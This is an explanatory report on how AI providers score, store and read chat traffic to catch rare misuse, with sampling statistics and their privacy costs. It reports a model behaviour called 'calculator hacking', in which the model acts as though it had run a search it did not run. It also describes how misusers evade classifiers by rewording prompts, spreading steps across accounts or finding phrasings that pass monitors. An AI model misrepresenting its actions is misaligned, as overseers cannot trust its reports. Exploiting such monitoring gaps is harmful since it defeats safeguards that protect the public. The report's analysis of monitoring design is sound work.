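# How much AI traffic must be reviewed to catch rare misuse, and what it costs in privacy

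## How providers check AI traffic for misuse

Misuse monitoring is the work AI companies do to find the few people who use their models for fraud, cyberattacks, weapons development or similar harm. A provider is the company that runs a model and enforces the rules on its use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the biggest. Some of their customers are organisations that buy access and pass it on, so the user, meaning the person who types, may be a customer's employee or client. Most users do nothing wrong, but a provider cannot identify those who do without examining conversations in some way. This can range from computing a score that nobody sees to having a stranger read the whole conversation.

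### From request to enforcement

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes what happens when a user asks ChatGPT to help chain several software flaws into a working attack.

OpenAI's first check runs on all conversations while they are still going on. A fast, coarse classifier, an automated system that scores text for signs of misuse, determines only whether the messages touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If they do, a slower model called a "safety reasoner" works out where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the internal activations of the model writing the response, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it works. When their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending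 the response to the user, checks the content, and then either resumes or blocks it.

The two tiers exist because a reasoning model takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all traffic, as OpenAI explains in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, its report on a similar model. Smaller classifiers therefore select what the reasoning model checks, and it sometimes runs after the answer has gone out. Screening with classifiers now takes much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), reports a system that needs over 40 times less extra computation than the paper's own single-classifier design. Savings of that size are a large part of why a provider can score every conversation.

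The user then gets an answer or a refusal. The refusal may come from the model, which providers train to decline harmful requests, or from the block on top of it. Anthropic can also steer the model's reply, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If a user seems to be after spam or malware, for example, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that the model works under. It stops Claude from responding at all only in "a narrow set of cases".

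Providers usually retain prompts and responses, meaning they keep them after the model has answered. How long they keep them depends on the product and the contract. Some approved customers have zero data retention, under which the provider keeps nothing after processing, with narrow exceptions.

Logs let providers run slower checks. OpenAI may send accounts that cross set risk thresholds to what it calls "deeper automated review". Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation for possible cyber misuse and for sessions in which Claude operates a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account.

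Human review comes late in the process, and it is hard to establish how often it happens. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April post mainly about violence, suggests that trained staff review every flagged account or conversation, then dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer investigation. In *Transparency & content moderation*, a page updated six days later, OpenAI wrote that its team "may review" flagged content. By September, its wording for biology and cyber was that manual review happens "in certain cases". Flags for violence may get human review more often than other flags, but none of the three documents gives a rate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages, which is hard to reconcile with the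 April wording. An older, undated statement from Anthropic describes a narrower role for its human reviewers, who audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

The last step is enforcement, where a provider can do nothing, warn the user, restrict the account, or ban it. OpenAI may also move an account to a stricter blocking setting, or invite the user to apply for a vetted-access programme if the work looks like legitimate security research. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI tells the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

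### Four meanings of "reviewed"

Companies and critics who say conversations are "reviewed" can mean any of four things, which differ greatly in what they expose.

Software gives nearly all conversations a low score, and no person sees the score or the text. Anthropic says its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes real-time detection "across user interactions". But not every classifier runs on every conversation. Anthropic deployed a classifier for nuclear weapons content on only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

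Even if nobody has read a stored conversation, a reviewer, an intruder or a government with a legal order could read it later. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026. That is a tiny number, but a provider that doesn't store conversations can't hand them over.

A model may then process the meaning of the conversation. A safety reasoner produces a verdict, and a summariser produces a summary. This exposes more than a score does. For example, a person who opens a good summary of someone's medical worries learns what those worries are.

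Finally, a person may read the conversation, which is what most people fear when they hear that a company monitors chats. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, but they still see the text.

A provider can check every conversation while people read almost none of them, because software can score all of the traffic.

### Messages, conversations, accounts, campaigns

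Prevalence is the share of traffic that is actually misuse, and it depends on whether one counts messages, conversations, accounts or campaigns. A message is a single prompt or response, and a conversation is one session of messages. An account holds many conversations, and a campaign is a coordinated effort that may use several accounts. The conversation is the natural unit for most of the arithmetic.

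In a hypothetical week, 10,000 accounts each hold ten conversations of ten messages. One fraud ring runs five of the accounts and uses four conversations in each for fraud. Only two messages in each of those fraudulent conversations look bad when read alone.

| Unit | Misuse | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 40 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Conversation | 20 | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
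| Account | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Campaign | 1 | no natural total | none |

Every row covers the same fraud, but misuse is more than twelve times as common among accounts as among messages. A misuse rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which unit was counted.

The choice also determines what a check can detect. OpenAI warns that a user can combine steps that are each permissible, across sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful. Part of a campaign can also take place outside the provider's view. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. A business customer may send requests from thousands of its own users through one account, so OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each user. Without these identifiers, a ban meant for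 one person could cut off all of that customer's users.

### Measuring a check

A violating conversation is one that is misuse under the provider's rules, whether or not anyone notices. Suppose, again with invented counts, that 100 of 10,000 conversations are violating and a classifier checks all 10,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
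| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are violating (100 out of 10,000, or 1%). Sensitivity is the share of violating conversations that the check flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that it flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are misuse (90 out of 189, or about 48%). Precision drops steeply as misuse becomes rarer.

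The false positive rate is easily confused with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. In this table, more than half of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is 1%, because that rate is the share of harmless traffic that gets flagged.

Published figures for real systems come mostly from test sets. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that its nuclear classifier caught almost 95% of the harmful exchanges in a test and raised no false alarms. The exchanges were synthetic, however, and the classifier could still raise false alarms on live traffic, where innocent conversations are far more numerous and much more unusual.

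Another test shows the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. The same trade-off applies to flagging ordinary chat, but the percentages don't, because they measure refusals in a biosecurity test.

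Sensitivity is the hardest of these quantities to measure on live traffic, because the provider needs to know about the ten violating conversations in the unflagged column, which its classifier missed.

### How much traffic, and how much misuse

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, put the company's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. Figures for daily messages are older and do not agree. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a page by the software vendor Superlines, gives OpenAI's latest official number as more than 2.5 billion, but Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700m weekly users over 4x from last year* says the company reported over three billion in August 2025. Both figures are probably low by now. Three billion messages from 700 million weekly users is a little over four per user per day, and at that rate 1.2 billion users would send about five billion. People also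 tend to use ChatGPT more over time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. At five billion messages a day, reviewing one in a million would mean reading 5,000 a day.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how much of this traffic is misuse. Published enforcement counts are a poor guide. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but the grounds for a ban include signing up from an unsupported country and other breaches of the terms of service, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page. In the same six months, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about one in ten appeals, but it is not the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appeal.

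The firmest figures on misuse are for child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Even these counts depend partly on the detection method. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known images. No such list exists for a new scam or a plan for an attack.

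Threats of violence reach the police far less often. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or two or three a day, but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company is to begin regular reports in early 2027.

The public evidence on fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks consists mainly of individual cases. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes OpenAI banning accounts used to run romance scams and covert political campaigns and to impersonate law firms and American officials. Such reports show that a kind of misuse exists but give little indication of how common it is. Biological and chemical weapons work is presumably the rarest kind, but it gets some of the heaviest monitoring because of the damage one success could do.

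Providers have also been wrong about what to look for. When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in June 2020, it expected above all that people would use it for political disinformation. It capped the length of the model's output because it thought the danger was long misleading articles, but a pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims, including spamming people about dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI had built its guidelines and detection tools around the risks it anticipated, and had to rework them as real cases came in.

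### The question and five answers to it

The first question is how much traffic a provider must score, store or read to find misuse that is rare and sometimes unforeseen. The second is whose conversations are exposed in the process, and to whom, given that nearly all of the conversations belong to people who have broken no rule.

There are five competing positions on how providers should check AI traffic for misuse. The first is to have people read a random sample of conversations, whatever their classifier scores, so that reviewers also see misuse the classifiers miss. The second is to score every conversation automatically and have people read only the flagged ones. The third, held by those most worried about patient, organised misuse, is to store traffic and link it across sessions and accounts, because the harm may show only in the pattern. The fourth, more technical position is to keep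 monitoring but hide the content from the provider's staff, who would receive only a short safety signal, such as a category and a severity. The fifth is that providers should not scan everyone's conversations to find a few offenders.

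## The case for reading a random sample

The simplest way for a provider to learn what people do with its model is to have reviewers read a random sample of conversations. Every conversation has the same known chance of being selected. Pollsters and epidemiologists use this method to measure things that nobody can count in full.

A random sample is unbiased. If one conversation in 1,000 is fraud, then on average one in 1,000 sampled conversations is fraud too, and that includes fraud that every classifier missed. A provider that counts only flagged conversations can't tell a fall in misuse from a classifier that has stopped working. Facebook had this problem with its "proactive rate" for hate speech, the share of the hate speech it acted on that its own systems found before users reported it. The rate had passed 97%, but Facebook (2021) conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost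 50% on Facebook* that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

People who read a random sample can also find misuse that nobody anticipated. A classifier trained to spot malware will probably give a low score to a new kind of romance scam, but a person who reads one can see that something is wrong. Such a check could have helped OpenAI in 2020, when it prepared for political disinformation but encountered medical spam instead.

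Few users lose any privacy when reviewers read a random sample. If ChatGPT handles about five billion messages a day and a typical conversation runs to ten messages, it handles some 500 million conversations a day. Reviewers who read 30,000 of them see fewer than one in 16,000. Random selection also doesn't single out nurses who ask about overdoses or engineers who ask about software flaws, as a classifier might. And an offender can't avoid being selected by rewording prompts to lower a classifier's score, although a well-disguised request may still fool the reviewer.

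The strength of this argument depends on what the provider wants from the sample. One clear example is enough to discover that a kind of misuse exists, but estimating how common it is takes many. If the provider wants to catch offenders and ban them, every case outside the sample is a failure. Discovery and estimation also intrude less on privacy, because the provider can strip out names and account details before anyone reads the text, whereas it must be able to identify users to ban them.

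### How large a sample discovery takes

Suppose that a share *p* of all conversations is violating and that reviewers read *n* conversations picked at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − *p* of being innocent. The chance that all *n* are innocent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one violating conversation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one case of misuse, the provider needs (1 − *p*)^*n* to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, the required sample is about 3/*p*.

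Estimating how common misuse is takes far more reading. The number of cases in a random sample varies by roughly its own square root, so a sample that should contain 100 cases will usually contain between 80 and 120 (two square roots either way). To get an estimate within about 20%, a provider needs around 100 cases, which requires a sample of about 100/*p*.

| Prevalence | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one case | Sample for an estimate within about 20% |
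|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion |

The total amount of traffic appears nowhere in the formula. A sample of 30,000 does the same job for a start-up with a few million conversations a month as it does for OpenAI, so the share of users whose conversations people read shrinks as the provider grows. (If the sample is a large part of all traffic, a somewhat smaller one will do.)

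Whether reading a random sample will catch misuse depends on how rare the misuse is. At a quick pace of one minute per conversation, one person could read 30,000 conversations in about three months of full-time work. Three million would take about 25 years, and 300 million about 2,500 years. A small team can therefore discover any kind of misuse that makes up one conversation in 10,000. But if people seek help with biological weapons in one conversation in 100 million, no team of human readers will find it by chance.

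The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every violating conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the sample has to double to 6/*p*. Missing violations is a particular worry with fraud, because a scammer's request for a friendly letter to a widower looks much like anyone else's.

### When the sample contains no misuse

If a provider reads a random sample of 30,000 conversations and finds no help with weapons, it can put an upper limit on how common such help is in its traffic, but it can't conclude that there is none.

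The limit comes from the same equation, solved for *p* instead of *n*. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a sample of *n* would contain at least one case at least 95% of the time. So when it contains none, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

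An example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand shows how weak the evidence from a clean record can be. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then described 167 patients, none of whom had reacted. By the rule, the new agent's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%. That is twelve times the old agent's known risk, so the 167 cases provided almost no evidence about which agent was safer.

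For the provider that found no violations in 30,000 conversations, the limit is one in 10,000. If it handles 500 million conversations a day, as many as 50,000 of them could still break the rules. A company could truthfully announce that a random audit had found no weapons work while thousands of people were attempting it.

However, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against mistaking this limit for a best guess. They prefer to start from what is already known. If doctors thought beforehand that the new contrast agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and very unlikely to be more than five times as risky, the 167 clean cases would bring the 95% limit down to 0.11%. But different starting beliefs give very different answers when the sample contains no events to correct them. A provider has little to base such beliefs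 on for a kind of misuse it has never seen, and it has an interest in believing that the rate is low, so the cruder rule is probably safer for a public claim.

### Why a random sample catches few offenders

Reviewers who read a random 1% of conversations have a 1% chance of catching a single violating conversation, provided they recognize every violation they read. That chance depends on the share of conversations they read, however large the sample is. A sample of three million is enough to discover misuse that occurs once in a million conversations, but on a day with 500 million conversations it would include only about three of the 500 cases.

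A random sample is more likely to catch repeat offenders. If an account holds *k* violating conversations and reviewers read a share *s* of all traffic, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For an account with 50 violating conversations, that chance is 39% with a 1% sample and 92% with a 5% sample. Random reading could therefore give a provider a fair chance of catching a busy scam operation. But with a 1% sample, the chance reaches 95% only after about 300 violating conversations, and by then the scammer has probably done most of the damage.

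A large random sample also requires a very large staff. One per cent of 500 million daily conversations is five million, which would occupy more than 10,000 full-time readers at a minute each. A 5% sample would need more than 50,000. If the prevalence of violations is *p*, reviewers who pick at random read an average of 1/*p* conversations for each violating one they see. At a prevalence of one in a million, they read the conversations of almost a million innocent people to catch one offender, so random sampling used this way no longer exposes only a few people. Providers that want to catch offenders usually use software to choose which conversations reviewers read.

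### Sampling by account

A provider can also pick accounts at random and read the conversations in each one. Light and heavy users are then equally likely to be picked, and reviewers can see patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

The fraud ring in the earlier example ran one account in every 2,000 and used four of each account's ten conversations for fraud, so one conversation in 5,000 was fraudulent. Reviewers who draw single conversations need about 15,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the fraud. If they draw whole accounts, they need 6,000 accounts, which contain 60,000 conversations. Reviewers learn less about the traffic as a whole from ten conversations by one person than from one conversation by each of ten people, because one person's conversations tend to be alike.

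As a compromise, the provider can sample in two stages, drawing accounts first and then a few conversations from each. If reviewers read three of the ten conversations in one of the ring's accounts, they have an 83% chance of seeing at least one fraudulent one. They then need to sample about 7,200 accounts and read about 21,600 conversations. That is not much more reading than a plain sample of conversations requires, and it lets them compare three conversations from each account.

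Reading whole accounts is more intrusive for the people selected than reading single conversations. One conversation might show that someone has a rash, while a year of them may also reveal their job, their debts and the state of their marriage. If the provider only wants to know whether a kind of misuse exists, it is hard to justify reading whole accounts when single conversations would show it.

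### How social media companies estimate prevalence

Online, random sampling has been used longest for estimation. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) describes how the company samples the content people have seen and labels how much of it should not have been there. It compares this to measuring how much of the air is nitrogen dioxide. The measure includes posts that Facebook found too late or judged wrongly, and posts that nobody detected or reported.

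Facebook samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. That makes sense for material that does harm by being seen. It doesn't make sense for AI models, because usually only the user sees a chat, and the harm comes from what the user does next.

Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the first estimate for hate speech, which made up 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views between July and September of that year. Because the meaning of an insult depends on language and culture, Facebook sent the samples to reviewers in different regions. An AI provider with users around the world would have to do the same.

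The company, now called Meta, still publishes such figures. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, while violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%.

All of these rates are close to one in 1,000. A sample of about 100,000 views can estimate a rate that size to within 20% of its true value, and a large company can review that many every quarter. Measuring misuse that occurs in one conversation in a million with the same precision would take a sample a thousand times larger. Meta's record is good evidence that random sampling can measure common violations, but little evidence that it can measure the rarest and most dangerous kinds. Meta also samples material that other people have already seen, while most chats have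 never had another human reader.

### Oversampling the suspicious conversations

A provider that already has a classifier can learn more from the same amount of reading by giving high-scoring conversations a better chance of selection, then correcting for the unequal chances. The standard correction, from a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, counts each case in the sample as 1 divided by its chance of selection, which makes the estimated total correct on average. A violating conversation that had a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two, and one that had a one-in-200 chance counts as 200.

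Suppose 100 of a million conversations violate a provider's policies, and the provider can read 10,000. A random sample of that size would contain one violating conversation on average. The provider's classifier gives high scores to 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 violating ones. The provider reads 5,000 of the high-scoring conversations and 5,000 of the rest.

| | Conversations | Violating | Read | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
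|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 40 | 2 |
| All others | 990,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 198 |

The reviewers now expect to find about 40 violating conversations, and the weighted total is still right on average, because 40 × 2 + 0.1 × 198 ≈ 100.

Individual estimates can be far from that average. Nine times out of ten, the reviewers find no misuse among the low-scoring conversations and the estimate is about 80. The tenth time, they usually find one case, and the estimate rises to about 278. The typical error (the standard deviation) falls only modestly, from about 100 cases with plain sampling to about 63, even though reviewers find 40 times as many cases. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 20 cases that the classifier missed. Oversampling lets a provider measure much more accurately the misuse its classifier already recognises, but it does not help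 find new kinds. It can even make them harder to find, because reviewers spend less time on the low-scoring traffic where new kinds are likely to be.

Pinterest has used the method every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. The system adds a small constant to every score so that every item has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for a conversation or post that could never have entered the sample. Items without a score get the day's median.

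In three unnamed policy areas, Pinterest's samples contained 6, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. As in the example above, that doesn't mean the estimates were 6 to 11 times as precise. Dobi and colleagues note that very uneven weights can make a sample no more informative than a much smaller one, and they track this on their dashboards. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each area, they can reliably detect a week-to-week change of about 5% to 6.5%. They keep the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were.

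The same approach can show what a classifier misses. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that sampling separately from different bands of classifier scores efficiently estimates recall, also called sensitivity. They then tried it on part of Reddit to see what a platform could report under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Pinterest used language models for most of the reading. Its system labels over a million items a day, about 100 times what its human reviewers managed, and people check a random portion of the results. If AI providers used the same method, a sample of three million conversations would take a few days to review, and people would read only a small part of it. Software would still process the meaning of all three million. The provider would also depend on the model's judgment, and even a very accurate model would not be reliable enough when misuse is very rare.

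### When mistakes outnumber the cases

Suppose one conversation in a million is a violation, and reviewers, whether people or software, recognise 90% of the violations they read. Suppose also that their specificity, the share of innocent conversations they correctly pass, is 99.9%, so they wrongly flag one innocent conversation in 1,000.

In a million conversations, they mark about 1,000 innocent ones and, with luck, the one that breaks the rules. If the provider reports the share marked as the misuse rate, its figure will be 0.1%, a thousand times the true rate.

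Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how to correct the observed rate of violations for reviewers' mistakes. The observed rate counts the violating conversations that reviewers recognise and the innocent ones they mark by mistake. If the provider knows how likely reviewers are to mark a violating conversation and how likely they are to mark an innocent one, it can calculate the true rate. The formula fails if the two are equally likely, because the reviewers' marks then carry no information.

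With the numbers above, the observed rate is 0.10009%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct answer, one in a million. But this works only if the provider knows the false positive rate almost perfectly. If the provider believes that rate is 0.1% but it is really 0.101%, the formula gives about 12 in a million. If it is really 0.099%, the formula gives a negative number.

A provider would measure the false positive rate by giving reviewers conversations it knows to be innocent. It would need about a billion of them to bring the standard error down to one in a million, which is still as large as the prevalence. The observed rate is also noisy. In a sample of a million conversations, the provider is looking for a difference of one, but the number of false marks varies by chance by about 32 either way.

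A more practical remedy is to check every marked conversation again. If a second reviewer makes mistakes at the same rate as the first, and independently, about one of the thousand false marks remains. The estimate is then about twice the true rate instead of a thousand times. But reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, since a conversation that looks like fraud to one careful person will often look like fraud to another. Meta may have two people label the same item and a third break the tie when it measures how accurate its removals are.

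Reviewers' mistakes do less harm to discovering a new kind of misuse than to measuring how common it is. A provider that finds one real case of a new scam among 1,000 false marks has still discovered the scam, as long as somebody checks the marks carefully, but it can't tell how common the scam is.

But one positive result should not convince anybody by itself. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. About 13,000 babies had already correctly tested negative, and the disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. They put the chance that Casey had it at only about 5%, even though the test had never been known to give a false positive. A reviewer who thinks they have found the first terrorist in 13,000 conversations should be similarly doubtful.

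Changes in labelling can also move the estimate for common violations. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity on Instagram appears to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for increases in several categories on Facebook and Instagram. Dobi and colleagues likewise find that daily swings at Pinterest often come less from sampling error than from labelling quality and changes in what people post. A larger sample won't remove swings that have these causes.

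### OpenAI's estimates of sensitive conversations

The best-known prevalence figures from an AI company concern distress rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users in a given week, and how many messages, showed signs of three problems.

| Sign | Users in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
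| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rates are three to seven times higher for users than for messages, for the same reason that fraud is more common among accounts than among messages. The two suicide figures are not strictly comparable, because the one for users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the one for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

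OpenAI wrote that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly, and that later figures might not be comparable. It explained in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which is also its estimated rate of messages about psychosis or mania. At that rate, a detector with a specificity of 99.9% would produce about ten false positives for every real case.

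OpenAI did not explain how it sampled the traffic or whether it corrected for such mistakes. The figures are therefore better evidence that an AI provider can produce estimates at this level than evidence that these estimates are right. The subject is also hard to judge. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the model's replies in such conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

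### Forecasting a model's behaviour from real traffic

OpenAI has since published a much fuller account of what it can learn from a random sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as inventing facts or helping with violence. After release, they graded a sample of real replies in the same way and compared the rates.

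The study measures the model's conduct, not users' misuse. The grader records nothing wrong if the model refuses to help someone build a bomb, or if it writes a polite business letter for a scammer. In the category for violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's real rate of 15.9 per 100,000 replies covers only replies in which the model went along with such requests. The number of people making them could be far higher.

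The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The paper reports only aggregate rates. The researchers included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API (which lets other software connect directly), and the coding tool Codex.

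Those exclusions are tolerable in a study of how a model behaves, but they would be a serious flaw in a search for misuse, because a random sample represents only the traffic it is drawn from. A careful criminal can switch off data sharing or use a temporary chat in seconds, and large automated operations are likely to use the API. Respecting users' privacy settings therefore makes the sample less useful for finding misuse, which leaves the provider with an awkward choice.

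Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to their release in return for free access to ChatGPT. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. Volunteers' chats may therefore be a decent substitute for private ones in studies of models, but they would be a poor substitute in studies of crime because few criminals would volunteer.

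Most of the forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the last one, though they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

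The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as in how the model's tools behaved, rather than from the sampling itself. The researchers estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for using random sampling to estimate rates of a few per 100,000.

Attempts to discover untracked behaviours had mixed results. An automated audit of the simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, even though nobody had been tracking it. The researchers acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

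For GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated how rare a new behaviour could be before they risked missing it. By the rule of 3/*p*, their sample of about 700,000 conversations had a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that occurs once in 233,000 conversations. But they required ten examples, because the audit might not recognise a new behaviour from one, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours at once. This raised the threshold to 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations, which is nearly seven times as common.

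The sample could miss anything much rarer than that. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. They suggest that future versions oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but warn that even this would not be enough for dangers that arise only from capabilities the old model lacked.

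## The case for scoring every conversation and reading what is flagged

Instead of relying on a sample to contain rare misuse, a provider can use software to score every conversation and have reviewers read only those with the highest scores. In the example below, two automated checks narrow 100 million conversations a day to about 1,100, of which 81 are real misuse. Reviewers who read 1,100 random conversations a day would see one case of misuse about every two and a half years.

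A classifier can also run during a conversation and block a letter that a scammer asks for, whereas a reviewer who reads a sample the next day may find that the scammer already has it.

### Catching people who must try many times

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Researchers had spent a decade trying to build models that nobody could trick, with slow progress. He argued that a provider did not need such a model as long as it caught people before they got enough help to do serious damage.

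His main example was a small group, without top experts, trying to make a biological weapon. He assumed the group would need many hours of advice and so make hundreds or possibly thousands of requests. He proposed that the provider train its main model without biology data and offer a separate model to people who need to ask about biology. Several automated monitors would score every request to that model. Human reviewers would audit the most suspicious requests, and the provider would ban offenders and report them to the FBI.

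Suppose that people can audit the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to the biology model. The group needs 100 requests, and each has only a 5% chance of falling in the audited 0.1%. The chance that auditors see at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

So a monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous requests could still stop nearly every group.

The calculation treats each request as an independent 5% chance. In practice, a group whose first request gets past the monitors has probably found a way of writing requests that will work again. If one group in five has done so, the provider can't catch more than 80% of groups, however many requests they make. Greenblatt answered that attackers get little chance to practise if they lose their accounts at the first detected attempt. He also wanted teams of biology and AI experts to test the system by trying to get about 50 varied requests past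 it.

The chance that at least one group succeeds also rises with the number of groups that try. If 200 groups tried, each with a 99.4% chance of getting caught, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. To limit this risk, Greenblatt proposed that the provider shut down the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build a biological weapon with the provider's models.

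The argument is weakest if a misuser needs only a few answers. The chance of detection falls to 40% with ten requests and 5% with one. Greenblatt doubted that a handful of good answers would help much, but acknowledged that others might disagree. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so his doubt is harder to rely on now.

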